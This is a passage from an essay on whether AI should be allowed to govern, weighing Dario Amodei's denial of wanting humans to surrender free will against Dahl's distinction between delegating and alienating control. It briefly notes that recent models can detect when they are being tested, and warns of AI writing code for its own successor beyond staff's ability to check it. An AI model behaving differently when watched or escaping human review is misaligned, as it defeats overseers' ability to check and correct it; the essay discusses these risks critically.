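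Amodei denied the same day that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. But *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. His denial makes his current beliefs clear but does not settle what some of his employees believe, which was the report's main claim.

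The employees' view, as Axios described it, is a form of guardianship in which the guardian is a machine. This version may well be stronger than Plato's, because a superintelligent AI would not need a financial stake in Anthropic and could know far more than any human expert. It could give Ana and Ben a much better estimate than 2%. But it would need values to choose between them, and those would come from its training, so the developer that trained it would have a large influence on the decision. Such a system might also have better moral judgement than people, but nobody knows how to check that, and recent models can often detect when someone is testing their behavior.

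Amodei's position depends on a distinction between governing and particular tasks. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often clearly desirable for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. The examples are reasonable, but they are not clearly separate from governing. A self-driving car follows somebody's decision about how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable for a faster journey. Writing software can also be more than a mere task, since by September Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code, including code used to build its successor.

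Dahl's distinction between delegating and alienating works better here than the one between tasks and government. People can let an AI system do almost anything if they can still see what it does, understand it well enough to object, and take the job back. By that standard, letting AI develop a cancer drug is delegation if a regulator reviews the drug before patients take it. Letting AI write the code that builds a company's next model is closer to alienation if staff can no longer check that code, even though nobody voted for or announced the loss of control. Amodei seems to see the danger, since he added that slowing or stopping some uses of AI may make sense, partly to limit how far AI can develop more powerful systems by itself.

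A majority could also openly choose to hand power to AI through the democratic processes that Amodei defends. It would be hard to object in principle if voters could reverse the decision at the next election. But if they could not, they would be deciding for everyone who came after them, including people too young to vote.
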